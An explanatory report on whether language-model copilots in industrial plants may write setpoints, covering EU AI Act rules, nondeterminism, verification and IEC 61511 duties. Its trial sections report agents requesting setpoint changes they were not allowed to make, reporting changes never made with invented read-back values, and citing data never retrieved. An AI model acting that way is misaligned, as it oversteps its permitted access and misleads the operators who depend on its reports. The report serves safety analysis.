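The two traffic systems and the patrol robots suggest that acting matters to whether a system is high-risk. But the pressure sensor and the grid anomaly detector are high-risk without acting on anything. The classifications of the two grid systems are especially hard to reconcile, because both systems look for problems and leave the decision to an operator. The Service Desk says the outage warnings are exempt because they are one precaution among several and the grid can run safely without them, and adds that a mistaken warning doesn't cause an outage. That deals with false alarms, but a missed warning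 could be more serious if the operators have come to depend on the system.

Advisory status probably helps a copilot when the plant's other protections would work just as well without the copilot, but much less when people rely on it to detect danger.

Write access doesn't automatically put a copilot in the high-risk class either. If a copilot trims setpoints in a district heating plant to save fuel, its purpose is efficiency, and separate equipment may handle every safety function. Slaughter and May, another law firm, reports that under another part of the draft, systems for comfort, convenience or optimisation aren't safety components if their failure is unlikely to endanger anyone. An optimiser that writes to the controls would still have a weaker case for exemption than one that only reads data, since the Service Desk exempts the traffic analysis partly because it doesn't directly trigger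 changes that could affect safety.

The European Commission judges a system's intended purpose from its sales material as well as its instructions and contract terms. A vendor that advertises a copilot as a way to prevent accidents at power stations therefore can't avoid the high-risk classification just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft treats connected agents as one system when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting the work between several agents doesn't avoid the classification either.

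A customer that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the legal obligations of the system's provider. A water utility might take on these obligations if it connected an advisory copilot to its emergency shut-off valves. This is a fairly strong reason not to let a copilot control safety functions, but a much weaker reason not to let it adjust a bounded setpoint that has no safety role.

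### Human oversight and the postponed deadlines

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it doesn't appear to require a person to approve every action. The Service Desk treats AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk but legal, and that system would be nearly useless if someone had to approve each change. A utility can keep people in charge by using an advisory-only copilot, but it may also be able to do so with a closed loop that an operator supervises and can stop.

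The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission notes in the draft that an amending law known as the AI Omnibus has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duties therefore weren't binding on the copilots vendors launched in 2025 and 2026, though vendors may be designing with the later dates in mind.

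According to McCann FitzGerald, a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly, although systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission's draft still gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 for existing systems. With either date, giving an advisory copilot write access after the cut-off could well count as a significant change, and the utility might then lose the exemption.

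The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. That version could still change which of the two grid systems counts as high-risk.

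## Is nondeterministic output a good reason to forbid writes?

Control engineers call a system deterministic when the same inputs always produce the same output within a known time. The heated tank's controller responds the same way every time to a given temperature shortfall, and it finishes each calculation before the next cycle begins. Emerson keeps AI outside the control loop to preserve this property.

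Language models' output is usually nondeterministic, but that alone is a fairly weak reason to forbid writes. Engineers can remove most of the variation, though this has drawbacks, and a guard layer can limit the harm from the rest. It is much harder to show that a model behaves acceptably in every condition the plant can reach, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

### How long an answer takes

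A model produces its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so longer answers take longer, and a busy server adds a wait. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured response times for a small model receiving twelve requests a second. Half the answers were complete within 2.15 seconds, but one in a hundred took more than 13.2 seconds. These measurements don't guarantee an upper limit, and a plant copilot would probably have a lighter load.

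CISA and its partners warn that AI may not meet the timing requirements of OT, although those requirements vary greatly by sector and matter more when the AI is actively involved in control. A 13-second delay makes a language model too slow for the fastest control loops, but not for adjusting the tank's setpoint. A guard layer could discard any command that arrives long after the readings it was based on.

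### How chance enters the answer

Much of the variation in output is deliberate. For each new token, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x, and the sum runs over all the tokens. T is a setting called the temperature, which is unrelated to the temperature of the tank.

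Suppose the model is generating the number in a setpoint command, and only two candidates are likely: 68, with a score of 2.0, and 71, with a score of 1.0. At temperature 1, exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, so the software picks 68 with a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, and 71 with a probability of 27%. At temperature 0.3, dividing the scores by the temperature widens the gap between them from 1.0 to 3.3, and the probabilities become about 97% and 3%. A copilot making this choice every ten minutes at the lower temperature would still send 71 about five times a day.

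Developers can stop this random sampling by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the token with the highest score. They can also keep a higher temperature and fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a seed for each request in SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers. The same input and seed always produce the same draw. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed only controls the randomness of sampling, and the scores can still change from one run to the next.

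### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a computer that keeps only three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are smaller.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, rejects a common explanation for the changing order in language models, which is that a chip's many cores finish their work unpredictably. The lab's example repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most models, and the results are identical to the last bit.

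The lab instead blames batching. A shared server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits up the sums in the way that is fastest for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sum of four numbers. When a request runs alone, one part of the chip adds a and b, another adds c and d, and the chip then combines the two results. When four requests run together, each part of the chip handles whole requests and adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The answer to an operator's question can therefore change because other people are using the server.

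Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 responses. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so responses can differ in wording without differing in substance. A setpoint command is far shorter than 102 tokens, and the output of a model that writes only the command may rarely vary.

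Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which gives their output many more chances to diverge. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, using BF16, a common number format that saves memory by keeping few digits. One reasoning model's score on a 30-question maths test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, or nearly three questions. The two non-reasoning models varied by less than 2 points on the same test. A plant with its own server could avoid some of this variation by keeping the same hardware.

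Rounding errors are usually tiny, so at temperature zero they change a token only when the top two scores are very close. The tank's copilot would almost certainly keep choosing 68 if those scores were 2.0 and 1.0, but it might not if they were 2.000 and 1.999. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the same errors also shift the probabilities at higher temperatures, but for the tank the result would be something like 73.1% instead of 73.0%, a trivial difference compared with the randomness of the draw.

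### What it costs to remove the variation

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS built on this work and reported an average slowdown of about 34%.

Other measurements have been less favourable. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests at once on SGLang, and only one needed a repeatable answer. Throughput fell by 56% because all eleven had to use the slower method. At twelve requests a second, repeatability raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds, and the slowest one in a hundred took at least 28 seconds. An engineer who also needed the output within a known time would have found that harder to guarantee. Zhao and colleagues found that fixing the order of additions cut throughput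 by up to 74%.

Both groups developed faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens at full speed, then recalculate them in blocks of a fixed size and redo any that don't match. This reduced throughput by less than 3% in the eleven-request test. CoRun fills every batch to the same size with dummy entries while it generates answers, and was 15 to 324% faster than fixing the order of additions. Its repeatability test used only 32 prompts per model and answers of at most eight tokens, but Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the method works.

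CoRun suits busy servers. When only one request was running and the batch size was above 64, it was slower than the method it was designed to replace. A control room with three operators looks a lot like that case, but it has the simpler option of processing one request at a time. Gond and colleagues acknowledge that switching off batching removes the variation, but they reject this option because it wastes so much of a shared server's capacity. A plant with its own server and few users might be able to accept that waste. Its copilot would then give repeatable answers, as long as the sampling is also fixed and the hardware and software stay the same.

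*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability a "tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit, and these results support that. But it isn't yet routine. vLLM, another widely used model server, labels the feature as beta in its *Batch Invariance* documentation, and LMSYS recommends its own version mainly for debugging and reproducibility. A vendor can fairly say that its current copilot isn't repeatable, but not that repeatability is impossible.

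### Repeatable is not the same as correct

If the right setpoint for the tank was 71 °C and not 68 °C, the copilot would have been right 27% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1 and wrong every time at a sampling temperature of zero. The paired tests by Taukoor and colleagues show how a perfectly repeatable model can still be wrong. Without live readings, it gives the same answer about switching on the heater at 40 °C and at 92 °C, and one of those answers has to be wrong.

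"The same input" also means the same text down to the last character. An operator who asks "Why is the tank hot?" on Monday and "Tank's running warm, any ideas?" on Tuesday has given the model two different inputs, and the answers may differ even with the sampling fixed. The input also changes if she repeats a question word for word after a long chat, or after someone has added a maintenance report that the copilot retrieves, because the model receives the chat history and the report along with her question.

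Software updates also limit repeatability. Zhao and colleagues guarantee it only for the same model on the same hardware and software, so a vendor that replaces the model can change the answers. A model can also get worse without changing, which CISA and its partners call drift. This happens when a plant starts producing data unlike the model's training data, for example after a change to the production process.

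### Operators vary too

Two operators may respond to the same alarm with different setpoints, and the same operator may respond differently at the end of a night shift. Plants let operators change setpoints anyway, so variation alone can't disqualify a copilot.

The comparison between operators and models has limits. Plants know from long experience how operators fail, and they train and supervise them accordingly. Operators at different sites are also unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a hundred plants running the same model could all get the same bad advice from similar readings. Making the model more repeatable would not prevent that and might make it more likely.

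A guard layer deals with variation more directly. If engineers have established that any setpoint from 65 to 75 °C is acceptable, it doesn't matter for safety whether the copilot sends 68 or 71. The guard layer also has to limit sequences of commands, because a copilot that alternated between 65 and 75 °C every ten minutes would pass a simple range check each time. Joo and Kim's limits on step size and total change per hour address this.

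A guard layer of this kind can't compensate for a command the copilot failed to send. So even a plant that gives a copilot write access shouldn't depend on it to cool an overheating tank.

### Why verification is the harder problem

Before engineers let software write to the controls, they need good grounds to believe that it will behave acceptably in every state the plant can reach. For the tank's controller, they can get these grounds by reading its rule, without testing every temperature. The rule makes the response to a shortfall of 3.1 degrees slightly larger than the response to 3.0. Nobody can read a language model's rule in this way, and a good answer at 70.0 °C doesn't guarantee a good one at 70.1 °C.

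Testing every state isn't possible either. If the tank had only four readings (temperature, level, valve position and inlet temperature) and each could take 100 values, there would be 100 million combinations, not counting anything the operator might type. CISA and its partners say it is vital to understand the states in which an AI system can fail to produce accurate results. They consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining a model's decisions are adequate for OT.

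Repeatability makes a model easier to test, but only a little. One test of a repeatable model shows what it will do with that exact input, whereas a variable model has to be run many times. Engineers can also replay a failure while they look for its cause. But the exact combination of readings, documents and wording in a test may never occur again.

When the guard layer keeps a setpoint within fixed limits, engineers can verify the guard layer, a short program with readable rules, instead of the model. They must also confirm that the whole range is safe in every plant state. The model's mistakes then affect energy use or product quality more than safety. Control logic has no comparable range, so engineers would have to verify either the model or every program it writes.

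### What a test campaign can establish

Testing can still establish an upper bound on a model's failure rate. If each command has a probability p of being unacceptable, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

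| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Duration at one trial every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 7 months |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Nearly 6 years |

A 1% limit on bad commands still allows more than one a day if the system issues a command every ten minutes. The same rule applies to hours of operation. HSE's limit for ordinary control systems is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Demonstrating compliance by testing alone would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years on a single plant. IEC 61511 also limits the failure rates a plant may claim.

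Simulation can shorten the wait, since many simulated tanks can run at once. However, the results depend on the quality of the simulation, and one in which sensors never fail can't show what would happen when a real tank's sensors fail. CISA and its partners recommend starting on test equipment, then moving to realistic setups with real hardware, and only then testing in production.

The trials also have to be independent. Replaying one prompt 300 times on a repeatable model counts as a single trial, and 300 readings taken a minute apart from a tank sitting at 70 °C are not much better than one reading. Joo and Kim's live runs in Korea have the same limitation because they cover only the conditions that occurred in the plant at the time.

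The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the plant will use the copilot. Engineers would learn little from three thousand uneventful afternoons about how it handles a start-up with a faulty sensor. They can test start-ups separately, but a plant that starts up twice a year would need 150 years to collect 300 real ones. Prompt injection is even harder to test, because an attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail, so a failure rate measured in ordinary operation doesn't apply.

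Any change to the model, including one that fixes a failure found in testing, restarts the count of trials. A vendor that runs one trial every ten minutes in a single plant and updates its model every three months would never reach 30,000 trials on the same version.

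## What happened when language models were allowed to change setpoints?

Researchers have let language models send commands to a few small pieces of real equipment and to much larger simulated plants. When the permitted changes were small, the models usually achieved the goal. They also requested setpoint changes they were not permitted to make and reported changes they had never made. In one simulation, a model's commands all passed every check but tripped a plant that would have kept running without them.

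### A dry-air plant in Korea

Joo and Kim's trial at the Korea Institute of Energy Research is the most realistic. Their plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, using the same kind of equipment as industrial dry rooms. A PLC controls its commercial dryer, chiller and air handler, and several research groups use the plant daily.

Before letting agents change anything, the researchers tested four models on nine tasks replayed from the plant's records, such as explaining why a machine had stopped. Each task contained a tempting wrong answer. The models avoided it in 60% of trials when they had only the names and units of the measurements, and in 80% when the prompt also described the plant. Lessons from past incidents also helped, but mostly when they were already in the prompt. When the lessons were in a searchable journal, the agents used the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials.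 A copilot that only advises operators could also fail to look up such lessons.

In the live runs, the agents changed setpoints through a guard layer. Each run had one goal and one setpoint the agent could change. In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C, and could change a humidity setpoint within a range of 3% to 7%. (The dew point is the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, so a higher one means damper air.) In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, give or take 0.3 °C, and could change the temperature setpoint of the supply air within a range of 15 to 21 °C.

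The dew point reached the band in all eight runs, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command, and stayed there. In one run, the agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% as the dew point neared the top of the band, as an operator might. The chamber reached its temperature band in four of its six runs, after about an hour. Other researchers' experiments had left the chamber unusually warm before both failed runs, so Joo and Kim can't tell whether the target was reachable. But in one of those runs the agent issued no command for three hours, which the warm chamber doesn't explain.

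The agent succeeded in 12 of 14 runs, which is a good result, but the job was easy because the agent had only one goal and the process responded slowly enough for the agent to correct its mistakes. The live runs had no operator or conventional controller for comparison, so they don't show that the agent was better than either.

### What the guard layer refused

The agents sent 61 commands to the guard layer, which refused 25 of them. Fifteen of the refused commands were for a setpoint that the agent wasn't allowed to change in that run, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Every setpoint change during the runs went through the layer.

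The 41% refusal rate overstates how often the agents misjudged the plant. They had the goal but no information about which setpoint they could change or how far, and they could get it only by having commands refused. Eleven of the fifteen disallowed commands named the chilled-water setpoint. An engineer new to the plant might well have tried the same thing, since the plant's own documentation advises adjusting that setpoint together with the supply-air temperature.

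The limit on total change was also tight for the warming task. A one-degree setpoint change warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, so the 3 °C limit allowed a rise of about 0.5 °C. This was slightly less than the 0.6 °C in the agent's instructions, but still enough to enter the band. The agent's repeated requests for more change after it reached the limit, which continued until five refusals in a row ended the run, are harder to excuse.

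Nobody knows how many of the 25 commands would have done harm, because none ran. But they show that an agent will try to change other setpoints that seem relevant to its goal, so a plant can't rely on the agent to change only the one the engineers intended.

### Reports of changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it hadn't made. The worst case was a warming run in which it issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes. For four of them, it also gave a value it claimed to have read back from the controller. Twice it noticed that the setpoint hadn't moved and attributed this to the plant.

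A guard layer can't stop this kind of error because there is no command to refuse. Suppose a copilot tells the heated tank's operator that it has lowered the setpoint from 75 to 70 °C, but it hasn't. When the temperature stays at 75 °C, she may start looking for a sticking valve. Joo and Kim conclude that the guard layer's log should be the record of what happened, not the agent's account. Showing that log next to the chat would be a simple precaution.

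Each of the agent's factual claims was also checked against the evidence the agent had at that point. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, between 24% and 68% of the claims in a run lacked support. With gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model from OpenAI, the range was 4% to 19%. An unsupported claim isn't always false, but an operator would have had no good reason to believe it.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that gpt-5.6-sol read the plant's data before every response, while GLM-5.2 often made statements about the plant without reading the data first. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only GLM-5.2 attempted the warming task and gpt-5.6-sol was also the main judge of which claims had support. A second model that judged the same responses produced very similar shares from run to run, so favouritism is a less likely explanation.

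Better software around the model may reduce unsupported claims. In two GLM-5.2 runs, the test program put the current readings into every prompt and asked again when the model answered without using a tool. In those runs, 31% to 38% of the model's claims were unsupported, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without this help, although the runs with help were also shorter.

*Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) describes a case in which a model sent commands and made up the basis for them. GPT-4o controlled the heater and fan of a half-metre-wide greenhouse containing a live plant. In one test, it had to warm the air from 28.4 to 31 °C using records of an earlier experiment, but the database query failed. The model then set the heater to 75% and switched on the fan, citing "historical data" that it had never retrieved. The fan is the greenhouse's main means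 of cooling, and the outside air was at 22.6 °C. Both commands would have passed a check on the permitted range, and only the record of the failed query revealed the problem.

### How the models compare with conventional controllers

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used language models as the controller in a basic control loop. The models set the power of two small laboratory heaters to hold their average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one of them. They compared the models with PID control, the standard formula for such loops, which uses the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

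| Controller | Equipment | Average error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | Real heaters | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | Real heaters | 1.03 |
| PID | Simulation | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | Simulation | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | Simulation | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 | Simulation | 1.88 |

The paper's abstract describes the performance as "similar", but the error in simulation was three times as large. One cause was delay. On the real heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, while the temperatures kept changing. The models were also bad at the physics. In one example, the predicted temperature was 3.3 degrees too high after only 30 seconds.

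These models are old, and a current one would probably do better. But plants already have cheap, fast controllers, so the result mostly confirms that a language model should sit above the basic control loops, if it is used at all. Vyas and Mercangöz, whose laboratory has funding from ABB, also suggest that agents may start as supervisory advisers before being given closed-loop authority.

A more useful comparison is with advanced process control, which moves setpoints as a copilot would. Rosenthal (2026) made this comparison in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, using a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. In one setup, a language model chose new purity targets every five minutes for model predictive control, a common form of advanced process control. In the other, the same kind of control had fixed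 targets.

When the column had to reach a new target away from its usual operating conditions, the agent's accumulated error was at most about 36% of the conventional controller's. When the column had to hold steady against a disturbance, the agent's error was about ten times the conventional controller's. Both setups used the same underlying controller, so the extra error must have come from the agent's changes to the targets. The poor result on disturbances also appeared with a second model, but the good result on new targets was not clearly confirmed. This is a single-author preprint about one simulated column, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But holding steady is most of what a continuous plant does, and Rosenthal recommends leaving that to conventional control.

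Evidence from real buildings is more encouraging, but the stakes are lower because a mistake in an office might only leave people uncomfortable. According to *ThermoLLM* (2026), one office trial of language-model control cut energy use by 47.9% and dissatisfaction with comfort by 26.3%. The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) notes that the trial lasted about seven and a half weeks and kept a human in the loop.

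### Can an agent recover a plant from a fault?

The case for write access is stronger during faults than in steady operation, because a fault can take a plant outside the conditions its automatic controls were built for. Vyas and Mercangöz first tested whether models could plan a recovery. They generated random maps of up to 25 plant states and the permitted moves between them, then asked for a route from a fault to normal operation. A checker pointed out invalid moves. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found a valid route every time within five corrections, while a small Llama model succeeded only 30% of the time on the largest maps. But an ordinary search algorithm would find the shortest route every time, and the maps didn't come from a real plant.

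*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) went much further. Alhazmi, who works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC, tested a model on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have long used as a benchmark. The model could change setpoints within limits, switch on control functions that engineers had already built, run an approved procedure, do nothing, or shut the plant down. It could not move valves directly.

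The test had 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. Basic control alone tripped the plant in 15 of the 39 runs. With Claude Sonnet 5 at its high reasoning setting, the plant stayed within its limits in all 39. The benchmark's conventional advanced control also managed all 39, and a fixed table of rules did as well at keeping the plant running. The solutions were already there for the model to switch on. The model clearly beat the rule table at diagnosis, finding the cause in all 15 dangerous runs, compared with 2 for the table. An advisory-only copilot could provide that benefit too.

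*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tests language model agents on a simulated plant that makes acetone and separates it in a distillation column. The plant's faults include failed pumps, leaks, lost cooling and a pressure sensor that reads low, sometimes two or three at once. The agent can't bypass the safety functions. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With three of the four models, it stopped in 5 to 11, depending on how the software checked their commands.

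Some of the rescues were simple. When a pump failed, the agent only had to identify it and start the spare, which ordinary control logic can also do. But a separate analysis of the four scenarios in which the condenser lost cooling found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. In those scenarios, the best choice was to call for help or shut down in an orderly way.

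The simulation also paused while the agent worked. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds to nearly 7 minutes, depending on the model and the check. In the fastest scenario, the plant stopped about 7 minutes after the pump failed. The slowest combination of model and check would have used almost all of that time on one decision, so its results probably look better than they would in a real plant.

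### Which checks helped

The OperAItor experiments compared five ways of handling the agent's commands. The first ran any command that was valid for the equipment. The second had the same language model judge its own proposal in another call. The third simulated the next 30 minutes before deciding. The fourth, called "rules", made checks such as whether there was evidence for the command, whether the agent had permission to give it and whether it followed the required procedure. The fifth combined these rules with a simulation.

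The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. GPT-5 nano appears twice because one version let it make a new decision every five minutes during a fault, while the other used it only after particular events. The two versions also diagnosed faults differently.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, after events | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
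| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Each number comes from one run per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The larger differences suggest that checks matter most for a weak model, or for one that acts often. Asking the model to review its own commands was the least convincing option, perhaps because it may repeat the mistake that produced the command. For the same reason, a guard layer should be a fixed program.

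A fixed program can also be too strict. Rosenthal's gate simulated 30 minutes ahead and blocked any target that would break one of nine limits. It intervened 590 times in a large set of tests, 534 of them when the product specification was exactly at a safety limit, so an agent aiming for the correct product was likely to be blocked. The gate corrected 318 harmful proposals, but engineers would have to choose the targets and limits together to make it usable.

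Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the strictest possible check in *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*. Their checker worked out the correct heating command from expert rules and rejected any other command from the model. If the model kept getting it wrong, the software used the rules' answer. This is very safe, but the checker could have controlled the heating without the model. A small model that can run on site agreed with the rules in 91.5% of 15,000 simulated steps and took about four seconds per answer.

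Another approach is to restrict which commands the agent can express. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, puts a digital twin of the equipment between the agent and the machines. The agent gets its information from the twin and can act only through the twin's functions. For the heated tank, engineers could provide a function for changing the setpoint but none for moving the trip. Xia reports high command correctness in prototypes and case studies, but says the approach depends on an accurate digital representation and safety-critical conditions still need human intervention.

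### Harmful commands that pass the checks

The most worrying failures are those in which every command looks acceptable. In one OperAItor scenario, a drum that collects liquid at the top of the column was leaking. An agent without a check lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the controls drew out even more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when there was no agent. Lowering that setpoint would have been ordinary on another day, so a simple range check could easily have allowed it.

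The simulation check avoided this failure by reducing the plant's throughput. But it had an unrealistic advantage because Vyas and Mercangöz gave it an exact copy of the plant, including the active fault. A real plant's simulation would be less accurate and might not include the leak.

Alhazmi's simulation gave the models no direct information about the disturbance, which is closer to reality. Three of the 156 runs with a model in control ended in a trip, and the guard layer had accepted every command involved. In one of them, GLM-5.2 treated a disturbance that would have passed by itself as a more serious fault and made a series of changes that drained a vessel. The guard layer accepted the changes because it checked them one at a time, and each was acceptable on its own.

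The models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action, although only this one led to a trip. This still matters because a real plant spends most of its time in conditions where the agent should do nothing. An agent that prevents trips during rare faults could cause more than it prevents if it causes a few during normal operation.

Alhazmi also ran Claude Sonnet 5 without the checks, and the plant still stayed within its limits in all 39 runs. This is decent evidence that the model's good results didn't depend on the checks, but not that a plant can do without them. In the original runs, the checks had rejected only three of Claude's proposals, all for reaching or slightly exceeding a fixed limit. They had rejected 27 from GLM-5.2, which Alhazmi didn't test without checks.

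### Why these trials can't rule out rare errors

The numbers are far too small to show that harmful commands or failures are rare. The Korean guard layer accepted 36 commands. Even if all of them were harmless and independent, the 3/n rule would only put the rate of harmful commands below about 8%. Claude Sonnet 5's 39 successful runs give almost the same bound for failures per run, but they were 13 scenarios repeated three times, so they weren't fully independent.

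Running the same tests for longer wouldn't help much, because they leave out many of the conditions in which rare errors are likely. Alhazmi didn't include faulty sensors or situations that the existing control functions and procedures couldn't handle. Neither Alhazmi nor Joo and Kim tested an agent against hostile instructions hidden in a maintenance report.

The worst recorded outcomes were also mild, partly because of how the researchers designed the tests. The Korean agents could change only one setpoint at a time within a narrow range, and in the simulated chemical plants the agents had no control over the protective trips. A trip loses production but is meant to leave the plant safe. These trials therefore support allowing small, bounded changes much more than changes to control logic or safety functions, which none of them allowed.

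## What do the competence and sign-off duties of IEC 61511 require?

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, such as the separate sensor, logic and valve that cut the heated tank's steam at 90 °C. Its requirements are in IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), which, according to its abstract, covers how to specify, design, install, operate and maintain these systems so that a plant can trust them to reach or keep a safe state. The standard applies IEC 61508, a more general safety standard, to process plants.

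IEC 61511 requires competent people to review and approve changes, which is a good reason to keep copilots from changing safety functions on their own. But this duty mostly doesn't cover ordinary setpoints. A lesser-known clause may matter more for those, because it concerns how often a failure of ordinary control forces the safety system to act.

### Competence, checking and approval

Clause 5 of IEC 61511 sets out how a company must manage functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. IEC's report *Functional safety* (2020) explains what the second edition changed in this clause and others. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*, a plant now needs a procedure for managing the competence of everyone involved in the safety system's life cycle. The plant must also assess these people against the work they do, both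 periodically and when a new person takes over a role. Primatech extends these requirements to the people who carry out hazard analyses.

The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* explain that people don't all have to be functional safety experts, but they must be able to do the task they have been given, such as installing a pressure transmitter. An engineer who approves a copilot's proposed change to a trip must therefore be able to judge whether the change is safe. If she couldn't have judged the same proposal from a colleague, the copilot's explanation doesn't make her competent to approve it.

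The 61508 Association's *FSA Guidance Document* (2019) separates four checking duties that are easy to mix up. Verification checks that each stage of the work produced what it should have, for example that the trip's program matches its written specification. Validation tests the finished system, for example by simulating a reading of 90 °C and confirming that the steam valve closes. In a functional safety assessment, people with some independence from the work judge more broadly whether the system provides the protection the plant needs. An audit checks whether people are following the procedures.

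The last duty is to control modifications. A plant must have procedures for proposing, recording, reviewing, approving and carrying out "changes to the safety instrumented system", except for replacement in kind, such as fitting an identical sensor. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes this requirement from subclause 5.2.6.2.2 of the standard's 2004 American edition.

These duties concern the judgement and approval behind a change more than who enters it. If engineers have specified, checked and approved a new trip setting of 92 °C, it makes little difference whether a person or a program loads it. A copilot could also draft the change or check it for mistakes. But if a language model chose a new trip setting and applied it in a closed loop, nobody would have time to review the change before it took effect, which would breach the modification duty.

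### Where ordinary control comes in

The modification duty covers changes "to the safety instrumented system". Moving the tank's setpoint from 70 to 71 °C isn't such a change, and neither is rewriting an ordinary control program that no safety function depends on. A vendor that cites the sign-off duties to forbid every write is therefore applying them too broadly.

Alarms are a partial exception. If the plant relies on an alarm so heavily that HSE counts it as part of a safety instrumented system, changing its threshold is a modification like any other. For a less important alarm, the modification duty may not apply, but the hazard analysis may still be based on the operator having a certain time to respond. Moving the tank's alarm from 80 to 88 °C would remove most of that time.

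The standard also covers setpoints indirectly, through the hazard analysis. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of the American committee for the standard since 1994, goes through Clause 8 line by line in a podcast. Clause 8.2.1 requires the analysis to describe each hazardous event, what contributes to it and how likely it is. The analysis must consider start-up, shutdown, maintenance and upsets as well as normal running, and record its assumptions. An analysis done before the copilot was installed would have assumed that operators and conventional software choose the setpoints. That assumption is false once a copilot can choose them too, even if the copilot has no connection to the safety system.

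Clause 8.2.3 requires a clear and traceable record, so the plant must be able to show where its estimate of the copilot's error rate came from. Marszal accepts a company standard, an outside analysis or the team's discussion as a source for such numbers. Discussion works for relief valves because engineers have decades of experience with them. Engineers have almost no experience with language models that write setpoints, and the trials so far are too small to make up for that.

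The second edition also added a requirement, in Clause 8.2.4, for a security risk assessment to identify weaknesses that someone could exploit in a deliberate attack on the safety system. The assessment should cover any copilot with a route into the control network. It should also cover an advisory-only copilot if an attacker could use its server to reach the safety system.

### Is a setpoint change a "change" in American law?

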